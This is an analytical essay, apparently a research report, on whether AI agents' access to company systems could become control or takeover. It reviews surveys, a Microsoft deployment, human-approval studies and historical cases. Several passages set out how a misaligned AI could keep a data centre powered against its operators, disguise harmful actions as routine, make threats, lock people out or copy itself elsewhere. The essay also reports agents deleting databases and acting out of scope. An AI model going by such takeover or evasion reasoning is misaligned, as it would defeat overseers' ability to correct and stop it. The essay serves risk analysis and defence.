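Parisel proposes that a company map this influence before deploying its agents. The company arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top (depth 0), departments below it (depth 1), and so on. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. This gives 1/2 for resources in different departments and 1/8 for resources that share a department but no smaller unit. The company then multiplies the distance by a factor between 1 and 2, depending on how sensitive the resources are.

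Next, Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if two conditions hold. The first agent must be able to write something the second reads, or the two must be able to exchange messages. The largest distance between what the first can write and what the second can read must also reach a threshold the company chooses. For agents that exchange messages, all their actions count toward this distance. An agent's effective autonomy then includes the actions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

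Suppose the water utility also has a purchasing agent. It reads the maintenance schedule to order spare parts, reads supplier accounts in the finance department, and makes payments. The schedule belongs to the operations department, so its distance from the supplier accounts is at least 1/2. With a threshold of 1/2, an arrow runs from the maintenance agent to the purchasing agent. The map would show the utility that an agent with no permission to spend money might cause payments by scheduling repairs.

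The same threshold would miss a more dangerous link. If another agent in the operations department read the schedule and switched off the pumps itself, the distance could not exceed 1/4, so there would be no arrow. Parisel says that the distance measures how far apart things are in the organisation, not how severe an action is, and he leaves local interactions to ordinary controls. The utility could catch this link by lowering the threshold, but it would then have many more arrows to examine. The map covers agents, so the technicians would not appear unless the utility added them.

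The method is a screening tool, and Parisel demonstrates it on an illustrative company. An arrow means influence is possible, not that one agent can command another. Still, his two points make the access premise more plausible than it looks from the permission lists, and they show how hard it is for a company to know what its agents can reach. Parisel cites a classic result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman on a narrower question, whether a user could ever acquire a given permission through a series of allowed steps. Even that is hard to decide in general unless designers restrict how permissions can change.

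### What organisations enforce

Surveys suggest that many companies do not even apply least privilege. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for a report published in August 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). Of the respondents, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave their agents least-privilege access. Only 34.2% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it acted. The rest relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access.

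EMA produced the report for Cequence Security, which sells products that control what agents can do. In its announcement, Cequence shortened the first result to 94% being "confident", omitting "at least somewhat". The sample covers only organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, so it shows little about smaller ones.

The figure in Mascellino's headline is the 65% who had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. It seems to combine the 29% who reported a measurable impact with the roughly 36% who caught a near miss, since these add up to 65% and almost everyone else reported no known case. TechInformed words the finding as acting outside "intended scope or authorized access", which covers two different failures. If an agent does something unintended with a permission it was given, the company granted too much. It would be much more worrying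 for the access premise if an agent got past its permissions, because that would mean the enforcement had failed. The 65% figure does not separate the two failures or show why the agents acted as they did.

Results also vary a lot between surveys. Only 3% of EMA's respondents said that agents shared or inherited credentials from user or service accounts, but in the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Baron reported, 43% said that agents used shared accounts. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 8% of respondents thought their agents never exceeded their intended permissions, whereas about a third of EMA's knew of no out-of-scope action. Differences in wording and in who answered may explain the variation, but it still means that no single percentage deserves much weight.

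The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that when an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents require human approval, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block the action automatically. If a company only logs such an action, the agent's scope is documented but not enforced. The survey had 418 respondents, and the Cloud Security Alliance says that Token Security, another vendor, financed it and helped write the questions.

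Many organisations also deploy AI tools without first thoroughly reviewing existing permissions. Syskit, which sells software for managing access in Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 people responsible for such systems at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. Poireault's (2026) *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* reports that 76% had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions first. It also reports that 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access, and 9% let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it.

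The lack of reviews matters because companies have often shared files too widely. In Syskit's survey, 41% of respondents had internal sites open to all staff without restrictions, and Syskit (2026) reports on its website that 58% said the wrong departments could see confidential content. An employee might never come across a file that somebody shared with everyone years ago, but an AI tool that searches everything the employee is allowed to see can find it in seconds without exceeding any permission.

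Every sponsor of these surveys sells a remedy for the problem it reports, and respondents described their own work with no outside check. These two biases probably skew the results in different directions. A vendor benefits from alarming results, but a security manager has little reason to deny using a control that is in place. This makes the low figures for least privilege and permission reviews somewhat more believable than the high figures for misbehaving agents. The low figures suggest that in many companies the access premise is closer to the truth than it needs to be, because they have not applied available limits.

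### A deployment with strict limits

Malik and colleagues describe how Microsoft enforced such limits on more than 20 specialised agents, which ran on network infrastructure across hundreds of data centres for eight months. They report that no agent made a change it had no permission to make. The system blocked all 47 attempts at privilege escalation that it detected, and it wrongly refused only 0.3% of legitimate operations.

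The agents could make some changes to monitoring and office systems, but they had read-only access to the core platform and could not connect directly to network devices. Each agent also acted under a combined identity, so it could do only what was allowed for both its own role and the person it was working for. This is the same idea as limiting a chain of delegation to the permissions everyone in it shares.

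But an agent that can only read cannot repair a network, so Microsoft also used more than 60 playbooks. A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested, and it may have permission to make changes. When an agent finds a fault, it hands the repair to a suitable playbook. Playbooks ran 1,474 times in the period. In the terms used for the water utility, the agents had no permission to change the core systems but had authority to get them changed. The playbooks kept that authority small, because an agent could start a playbook but not rewrite its steps. A technician who follows any schedule they are given would limit an agent much less.

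The result of "no unauthorised writes" does not cover harmful changes that were authorised, such as a playbook that ran at the wrong moment because an agent had misread a fault. The 47 attempts are only those the system detected. All six authors work at Microsoft and are reporting on their own system, so the figures need independent confirmation. They also come from normal operation, in which agents mostly overstepped by mistake. A capable AI searching for a way through would be a harder test. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their rules do not fully handle cases in which one agent's output becomes another's input, the composition problem that Parisel describes.

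Even so, the deployment is good evidence that an AI can run in a critical system without having access to everything in it. It is weaker evidence that limits like these will last. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI broader affordances and permissions, and they think more advanced systems might persuade people to grant more or get around the limits in ways nobody can yet foresee. Microsoft could keep its agents from changing core systems because engineers had already written playbooks for the repairs. A company that wants an agent to fix faults that no playbook covers will have to let it do more.

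## What monitoring and human approval add

The same permission covers good and bad uses. For example, an agent allowed to pay invoices below a set amount can pay a forged one, and the payment system will accept it. A company that has to grant this permission can still check how the agent uses it. If these checks work, they weaken the control premise, because an AI does not control a system if people can reliably stop it.

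### Preventing, noticing and undoing

Oversight of an agent combines approval, monitoring and response. Approval can prevent a harmful action because a person or program has to agree before the agent acts. Monitoring lets people notice an action while it happens or afterwards. Response means stopping the agent or undoing what it did.

At the electricity company in the earlier example, an accountant might have to confirm each payment the agent proposes. Software might flag payments to suppliers the company has never used. If a flagged payment turned out to be a mistake, someone could recall the money or cancel the agent's credentials.

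Approval fails if the accountant confirms a forged invoice, but if the accountant refuses it, no money has been sent and there is nothing to undo. However, every payment has to wait for approval. Monitoring causes no delay, but an alert does not recover any money, so it is useful only together with a response. The organisations in Baron's survey that only log sensitive actions and check them afterwards rely entirely on responding in time.

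### How much time a response has

Monitoring protects a company only if people notice the harm and respond before it is complete and irreversible.

Suppose the agent approves a forged invoice at 2 p.m. and the bank sends the day's payments at 6 p.m. The company can't recover the money after that, so H is four hours. An accountant who reads the alert at 3 p.m. and cancels the payment at 3:30 prevents the loss, but one who reads it the next morning is too late.

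For some actions, H is far too short for any person. In April 2026 Jeremy Crane, founder of the car rental software start-up PocketOS, said that a coding agent had deleted the company's main database and its backups with a single command. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports his account, including a 30-hour outage. The company's cloud provider, Railway, carried out the command without asking for confirmation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that Railway also kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, so the deletion removed the backups needed to undo it. Crane blamed these arrangements more than the model.

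Companies usually take hours to detect and respond to incidents. The security company Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. They estimated that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). These figures mostly describe human insiders, since respondents attributed only 28% of incidents on average to AI or other autonomous systems. For agents alone, SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 55% of EMA's respondents needed hours to respond to an out-of-scope action. Privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring were the most common barrier to detection in the Trellix survey, named by 46% of respondents.

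A company can also meet the condition by making H longer. If PocketOS had kept a recent backup with another provider, it would have lost some hours of work, no matter how late anyone noticed the deletion. Few companies seem able to recover that easily from their agents' actions. Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery software, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that 88% could not roll back an agent's actions without disrupting their systems. This is a demanding standard, because a company that can restore its data after a short outage still counts among the 88%.

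For a takeover, H would be the time an AI needs to reach the point where people can no longer remove it. Nobody has measured this. If it takes months, fifteen hours is quick enough, provided someone recognises what is happening. If the AI already has everything it needs and the last step takes minutes, only a requirement for human approval or an automatic response could prevent that step.

### How many people approval would take

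Approval does not depend on speed in this way, but it takes a lot of labour. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes 200 actions a day, for a total of 200,000. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 960 in eight hours without a break, so checking everything would take about 208 reviewers.

Thirty seconds may be enough to confirm that an invoice matches an order, but not to understand an unfamiliar program. If reviewers spent five minutes on each action, the company would need more than 2,000 of them, about two for every agent.

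If reviewers check only the riskiest 1% of actions, about two people can review those 2,000 actions at 30 seconds each. But safety then depends on how the company chooses that 1%, because reviewers never see a harmful action that the selection ranks as routine. If the selection includes 90% of harmful actions and reviewers reject half of those, approval stops 45% of harmful actions (90% × 50%).

In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Token Security funded, 53% of respondents already let AI agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones, according to TechIntelPro. Another 24% had a person involved in most tasks, and 13% reported fully autonomous agents.

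One simple rule would be to have people review every action that can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests this might be feasible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled about a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) that customers' software made through its public interface. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the imaginary company's agents would take 1,600 irreversible actions a day, again enough work for about two reviewers.

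However, a Claude model made these classifications and judged each tool call in isolation. Half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can reverse most changes, so the share could be much higher in a bank or a hospital. The rule would also miss harm that builds up through reversible steps. In the water utility example, anyone can change the maintenance schedule back until a technician acts on it.

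### What people do when asked to approve

Organisations are asking for approval less often. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said that AI in their organisation now decides and acts in cases that would have needed a person's sign-off a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent investigate a security problem or change a live system without anyone checking its work.

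The 70% figure shows a direction, but we can't tell much from it about how far organisations have gone, because a respondent could say yes on the basis of one minor action. The survey's results on monitoring are more informative. While 84% claimed they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. The other half may be unable to work out afterwards what an agent did, which also makes it hard to undo. The article quotes Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio on the results. Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits if readers conclude that agents have too much freedom.

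Usage records are better evidence than surveys because they show what people did. When Anthropic collected usage data in late 2025 and early 2026, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before each action by default. New users turned on automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

These experienced users were still paying attention. They interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, where a turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise a colleague, and it may use attention better than confirming hundreds of harmless commands.

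People's reasons for interrupting Claude Code make the interruptions less reassuring as protection against a misaligned agent. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People were mainly trying to get better work out of the agent, so they would have little reason to interrupt a misaligned agent that did good work while also doing something harmful. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. But those pauses depend on the model's willingness to ask, so they are another limit that holds only if the AI complies.

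Anthropic also found that people were involved in some form in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones, where oversight might matter more. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer. Across all calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. The true figure could be higher, because customers may review work in ways Anthropic can't see. These figures cover only Anthropic's models.

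### How carefully people check

Human approval protects a company only if the approver would refuse a harmful action. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They distinguished reviewing finished code from approving the agent's actions along the way, such as running a command or reading a file, because an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

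Some of those actions may have been harmless, in which case ignoring them was reasonable. More worryingly, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Either way, telling people about the danger does not seem to be enough to make them check. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not apply more widely.

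Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which helps explain these habits. Participants decided how closely to check an action based on its risk, its place in the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. They were less sure what agents did out of view. The researchers warn that repeated approval of the same request may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference.

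The requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. (Some reports must fall into both groups.) For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, so even a careful user who reads only the prompt would approve it, but approval allows any code that the script contains.

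Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of human approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

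At 30 seconds per action, the reviewer in the arithmetic above would reach 50 prompts after 25 minutes. Even if the company selected all the dangerous actions for review, reviewers as inattentive as these testers would stop about one in seven of them.

That is probably too pessimistic for reviewers whose only job is to find dangerous actions. The testers were trying to finish coding tasks, none of their own code or data was at risk, and nobody had told them what the study measured. But a well-disguised command would be harder to recognise than the ones they saw. Anthropic used the study to justify a change in its product, so it had a reason to want human approval to look weak.

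The change replaced most permission prompts with an automated check, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Requiring both to approve a command would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The testers added almost nothing in this setting, although Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic also found that the automated check's performance did not decline over a session. But if the same kind of model does the work and the checking, a flaw in its training might affect both.

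Real users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are presumably safe, so this does not prove that users are careless. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, so they clearly do read some requests and push back. A plan describes the work in terms users care about, and they see far fewer plans than commands. Asking people to make a few large decisions may therefore use their judgement better, though approving a plan does not ensure that the agent follows it.

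People can also become less strict over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how people review changes that coding agents propose to open-source projects. Between each reviewer's earlier and later decisions, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, still well under half. Reviewers also put less effort into comments, and proposals waited longer. The rise remained after Yu and colleagues controlled for the date to account for agents improving over time, and approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. They consider habit under a growing workload the best explanation, without ruling out that some of the extra trust was justified.

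### The case for other kinds of oversight

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly and remain under human control, accept that having a person approve every action usually fails. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that it removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or a competitor with a less safe system wins. IDM reports that more than 80% of respondents to the Rubrik survey said agents require more manual oversight than they save in efficiency, which fits the claim that approval removes most of the benefit.

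But Narayanan and Kapoor regard approval of every action as one extreme form of oversight. They prefer methods that let people intervene when it matters. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, and monitors can alert people when it behaves unexpectedly. A circuit breaker stops operations automatically when some measure passes a safety threshold. Stock exchanges introduced new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and designers can make actions reversible.

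Several of these methods address the timing problem. A circuit breaker makes N and R almost zero because no person has to notice anything or decide what to do. Reversible actions make H longer. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem "particularly hard". They also want limits outside the AI, so that it cannot overcome them just by improving its own design.

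Developers seem to want similar protections. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

The main objection is that auditing, monitoring and undoing an AI's actions all depend on someone recognising the harmful ones, which is harder when they resemble normal work. A forged invoice may have the same format, supplier and amount as a real one. Anthropic notes that when a coding agent sends code to another server, it can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public. A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell which it is.

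Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often can't detect whether it is helping with a crime. Their example is phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords or other secrets. An attacker might ask a model to scan social media profiles, pick out employees and write persuasive emails. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the harm comes from how the attacker combines them. A monitor that assesses an agent's actions one at a time has the same difficulty.

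They propose placing phishing defences where the relevant information is available, such as in email filters and web browsers. This can work for agents too. Anthropic's check looks up whether the destination is public before allowing the code to be sent. The electricity company could compare each invoice with a purchase order and a delivery record. But somebody has to know in advance which fact distinguishes the harmful case from the normal one, and the agent must not be able to change the record of that fact.

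In the survey Aembit commissioned, 68% of organisations could not even clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*. Developers can sometimes look for an agent's purpose in the reasoning it writes as it works, but The Stack says OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

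The objection is weaker against circuit breakers and other fixed limits, because they don't require anyone to recognise harm. If the electricity company stops all automatic payments once they pass a daily total, the limit applies to real and forged invoices alike. An agent could still forge a few small invoices without reaching the limit, but the company would know the most it could lose in a day. The rule that stopped technicians from taking both of a district's pumps offline worked the same way. But fixed limits also block some legitimate work, and they protect only against the kinds of damage their designers thought to measure.

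Narayanan and Kapoor are confident because they expect that AI systems will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI assistance. Writers who worry about takeover usually expect the opposite, and a much more capable AI would presumably be better at making harmful actions look normal. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, although a mistake in oversight could matter most in the armed forces.

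## The difference between running inside a system and controlling it

If oversight fails at a power company and nobody stops the company's AI in time, the AI can make full use of its access. According to the control premise, enough access amounts to control or soon becomes control, so whether the premise is true depends on what control requires. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on losing control of AI often don't define control, which leaves it unclear what people would lose.

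Under one definition, setting and reliably achieving goals counts as control only if the outcome would not have happened anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever people do. A lottery winner was not in control either, because luck is not reliable. Control also has to survive resistance, so an AI that keeps the lights on in a company where everybody wants them on may control nothing, and nobody can tell until its goal conflicts with theirs.

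Whether someone is in control also depends on the goal. In Chin and colleagues' example, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directly controlling each sheep. Similarly, an AI might be able to decide whether a district has electricity tonight but not whether it has electricity next month, so it makes little sense to ask whether the AI controls the grid without naming a goal.

### Four requirements for control

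Chin and colleagues set out four requirements for control, drawing partly on cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves. To see how demanding these requirements are, imagine that a power company lets an AI in its control room open and close every breaker, a switch that connects or disconnects part of the grid. During a winter of shortages, the company decides to ration electricity. The AI is misaligned and tries to keep one data centre fully supplied because its own servers are there.

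The agent first has to keep its overall goal all winter while setting smaller goals and replacing them when they fail, such as when a line goes down. An agent that starts each task with new instructions and no memory of the last one would struggle to do this. The company can also replace or retrain the model. But if the goal came from the model's training, every new copy would start with it, so restarting the agent would not help.

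Next, the AI needs a working control loop, in which it senses the situation, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses the result. Its instruments report the load on each line, and the breakers let it respond within seconds. But Chin and colleagues also say that a good decision-maker needs a good model of its environment, and this environment includes the staff. The AI has to predict what the engineers will do when they notice that one building never loses power, and it has no sensors where they discuss it. An AI in the business network has a much weaker control loop. If it sees only data exported once a day, it may learn of a power cut at the data centre many hours too late.

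The third requirement is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby called this requisite variety. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard can't keep a room warm, and neither can a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. At the power company, the AI can route electricity around a broken line but can't repair the line without crews, vehicles, spare parts and money. It also needs an effective response to people who get in the way, such as a manager who orders its shutdown or a technician who drives to a substation and works the breaker by hand.

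Finally, if a system contains people or machines with goals of their own, those goals must fit the controller's goal well enough. In another example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company can use bonuses and rules to get its drivers to deliver parcels, even if they don't share its ambitions. Similarly, the repair crews would fix the line to the data centre because they believe the company wants it fixed. The AI's control would then depend on their ignorance and might end when they found out.

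Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between the last two requirements. A subordinate with more freedom can handle more problems but can also depart further from the plan. If the AI tried to hide its purpose by giving the crews only narrow orders, they would cope less well with a storm.

Access to every breaker gives the AI a way to intervene and some capacity, but far from everything it needs. A defender of the control premise can reply that the company already has the rest: sensors, repair crews, a budget and employees who follow instructions. An AI inside the company can use all of these as long as its actions look like the company's own. So the premise is most plausible for an AI that pursues its goal secretly, and least plausible once people know about the goal and resist. But a takeover has to last despite resistance, so the AI would eventually have to manage without people's cooperation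 or leave them no way to withdraw it.

### Disrupting, blocking and directing

An AI with access could do three things that people often describe as taking control.

| | At the power company | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting | The AI opens breakers and a district goes dark | One effective action |
| Blocking | The AI changes passwords so that engineers can't operate the breakers remotely | An effective action, and the ability to keep people out |
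| Directing | The AI keeps its data centre supplied all winter against the company's wishes | All four requirements for as long as the goal lasts |

Only directing a system meets the definition of controlling it as a whole. Disrupting a system is much easier, just as crashing a car is easier than driving it across a country. Evidence that an AI could cause a blackout is therefore weak evidence that it could run the grid for its own purposes.

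An AI that can disrupt a system could try to control it by making threats. It could warn the power company that the city will lose power if anyone cuts off the data centre. Criminals who lock companies' files for ransom do the same, and some companies pay. But a ransom is usually a single payment, while the AI would need people to obey for months or years. The threat would also reveal the AI, and the company could use that time to find a way to operate the breakers without it. Threats would work better if the company could not find every place where the AI had access, or could not replace what the AI could destroy.

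### Losing control when no AI gains it

People can lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that receive more fake evidence made with AI than judges can check. The judges become less able to reach sound verdicts, but no AI gains the power to decide cases.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use the safety engineering view that people lose control of a system when it leaves its safe limits, even if nobody else is in charge. In reviewing other meanings, they distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps as part of a slow loss of influence. Of the meanings they describe, the closest to a takeover is "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control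 the people who used to control it.

Stix and colleagues sort losses of control into three degrees by how much harm they do. They took twelve scenarios from the literature and placed each on a graph by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They used economic impact as a stand-in for both, on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100.

- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. It stays below the level of economic damage that the US government uses to define a national-level event. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would belong here.
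- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. People can contain it, but with difficulty and possibly at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. The example they give is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues say the scale's boundaries are not exact. A bigger problem for the control premise is that the scale doesn't measure who has control afterwards. A long national blackout could count as bounded loss of control even if the AI that caused it gained nothing. They also left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method, so a takeover that most people survived has no clear place on the scale.

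In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) include permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction and irreversible collapse. People might survive and even live comfortably, but they would have no realistic way to regain influence over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that showing AI could cause severe disruption takes less evidence than showing it could cause any of these permanent outcomes.

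### Cortés in Tenochtitlan

Cortés, one of the conquerors Kokotajlo uses as precedents for a takeover, spent more than half a year inside the Aztec capital and tried to use his position there, but then lost the city.

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519 as a guest of the emperor Moctezuma, with a few hundred Spaniards and some local allies. Within about a week he took Moctezuma hostage and then tried to rule through him. In May 1520 he left for the coast to confront a rival Spanish force that had come to arrest him. While he was away, his deputy attacked Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés came back in June with more soldiers, but the Aztecs no longer obeyed Moctezuma, who died soon afterwards in disputed circumstances. At the end of June the Spaniards fled the city by night and lost hundreds of men.

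Cortés returned in 1521 with ships for the lake and a huge army of local allies. By then, smallpox had killed many of the inhabitants, including Moctezuma's successor. The city fell in August after a siege of about three months.

In the winter of 1519, Cortés had access that few intruders have had. He lived in the Aztec capital and held its ruler, Moctezuma, captive. But his power depended on people who obeyed Moctezuma, and they stopped once they saw that Moctezuma's orders served the Spaniards. Cortés had a few hundred soldiers, who relied on their hosts for food, and they could not force a large city to obey. Some historians doubt that he ruled through Moctezuma at all, and the accounts of the captivity come largely from Cortés and his companions, who had reason to exaggerate.

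An AI might do better than the Spaniards in some respects. The Aztecs could see who the Spaniards were and where they slept, but an AI's orders might look the same as the company's, and it might run on the same servers as the company's other software. That would make it harder to surround or expel. A company might also depend on its AI, whereas the Aztecs could run their city without the Spaniards.

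In another respect, the AI might do worse than Cortés. After he lost the city, he could retreat to nearby allies and rebuild his army. An AI that people delete from their servers survives only if it has already copied itself elsewhere, which is one reason Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need a headquarters.

### Terry Childs and San Francisco's network

Terry Childs, whom Pistillo and colleagues list among their human insiders, was San Francisco's principal network engineer. According to the California Court of Appeal in *P. v. Childs* (2013), he became the only person able to administer FiberWAN, the city's new fibre-optic network. He had built and configured much of it himself, and by spring 2007 he had changed the passwords and refused to share them with his assistant. His manager knew this was dangerous but did not confront him, partly for fear that Childs would do less work.

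Childs also made himself hard to remove. He kept the settings of the network's main devices only in a type of memory that loses its contents without power. Restarting a device is a normal way to recover a lost password, but here it would have erased the settings. When colleagues heard about possible layoffs in May 2008, he told one of them, "I have the keys to the kingdom." (He later said that he was joking about his skill.)

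On 9 July 2008 Childs's managers told him they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He first said he no longer had access, then gave them passwords that did not work. Until 21 July, according to the California Court of Appeal, neither city staff nor outside experts could administer the network. They could not diagnose faults, change settings or connect new departments, and they had to postpone maintenance that involved cutting the power. But the network kept running, and the more than 65 departments that used it had no outages. The police arrested Childs on 12 July, and on 21 July he gave the mayor the correct passwords through his lawyer. A court sentenced him to four years in prison and later ordered him to pay almost $1.5 million in restitution.

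Childs blocked the city very effectively but could not direct it. Prosecutors argued that he wanted to protect his job, while he said he wanted to protect the network. If the prosecutors were right, he failed, because he lost the job. The police, the courts and the mayor's office used the network but did not take orders from whoever ran it, and they had other ways to put pressure on him.

The cost of replacing what he held also limited his power over the city. An expert estimated that rebuilding the settings would have cost $300,000, on top of what the city was already spending to get back in. No city would hand over its government to avoid that expense. An AI would have more bargaining power if it alone could operate something that people could not rebuild in time, such as the control system of a national grid.

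Childs gave up the passwords after nine days in custody with bail set at $5 million, but an AI can't go to jail, and it is unclear what comparable pressure people could put on it. They could delete it more easily than punish a person, but they would lose the settings if it held the only copy. Copies of the same AI could also lock many cities out at once, and there might not be enough experts to help them all.

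### The attack on Ukraine's power companies

The intruders who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine on 23 December 2015 came closer to the power company example. The most detailed account here is SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). SANS trains security professionals, and E-ISAC collects threat information for the North American electricity industry.

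The attackers sent employees emails with infected documents and appear to have had access for more than six months before the outage. They stole passwords and used them to enter the control networks through the companies' own remote connections. One afternoon, they operated the control systems directly, much as an employee would, and opened breakers at three regional distribution companies, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. SANS and E-ISAC stress that malware alone did not cause the outage.

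They also tried to stop the companies from recovering. They erased computers and damaged the devices that carry commands to the substations, so that operators could not close the breakers remotely. At one or more companies, they arranged for the backup power to fail and flooded the call centre with calls.

But the attackers could not stop people from driving to the substations. SANS reports that field staff closed the breakers by hand and restored power everywhere within three to six hours, even though the control software was still infected. The companies ran their networks with limited functions for some time afterwards. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and reached only a small share of customers, though they expect the companies saw it as severe.

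The case is a weak test of the control premise, because the attackers may never have intended to keep control of the grid. We can conclude only that they had six months of access, planned well and sabotaged the recovery, and caused a power outage of a few hours. A group that wanted to keep control might have prepared differently.

An AI that the company had installed would not need to break in. If it also scheduled the crews and handled their messages, it could send them to the wrong substations or tell them that a dangerous line was safe.

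The recovery also depended on old equipment. Behr and Sobczak (2016), in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*, report that the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era. SANS warns that utilities with more automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. A company that removes its manual controls, or stops training people to use them, loses the defence that worked in Ukraine.

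### Whether many footholds add up

The police in San Francisco could arrest Childs because he did not control them, and the crews in Ukraine could reach the substations because the attackers did not control the roads or the vehicles. A defender of the control premise can argue that an AI inside a power company lacks control only because people elsewhere can intervene. If AIs were also inside the police, the telephone companies and the army, there might be nobody left who could intervene.

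The chance that an AI has access to every system it needs for a takeover depends heavily on whether it would gain access to these systems independently or for a common reason. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover needs ten systems and the AI has a 30% chance of sufficient access to each. If the ten are independent, the chance of sufficient access to all of them is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million.

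Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a flaw in software they all use, gives the AI access to all ten systems 10% of the time. For the overall chance of access to each system to stay at 30%, the AI must gain access to it about 22% of the time when the shared cause is absent, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22 is about 0.3. The chance of access to all ten is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22^10, which is almost exactly 10% and about 17,000 times higher than when access to each system is independent. Examining each system separately would not reveal this difference, because the risk for each is 30% in both cases.

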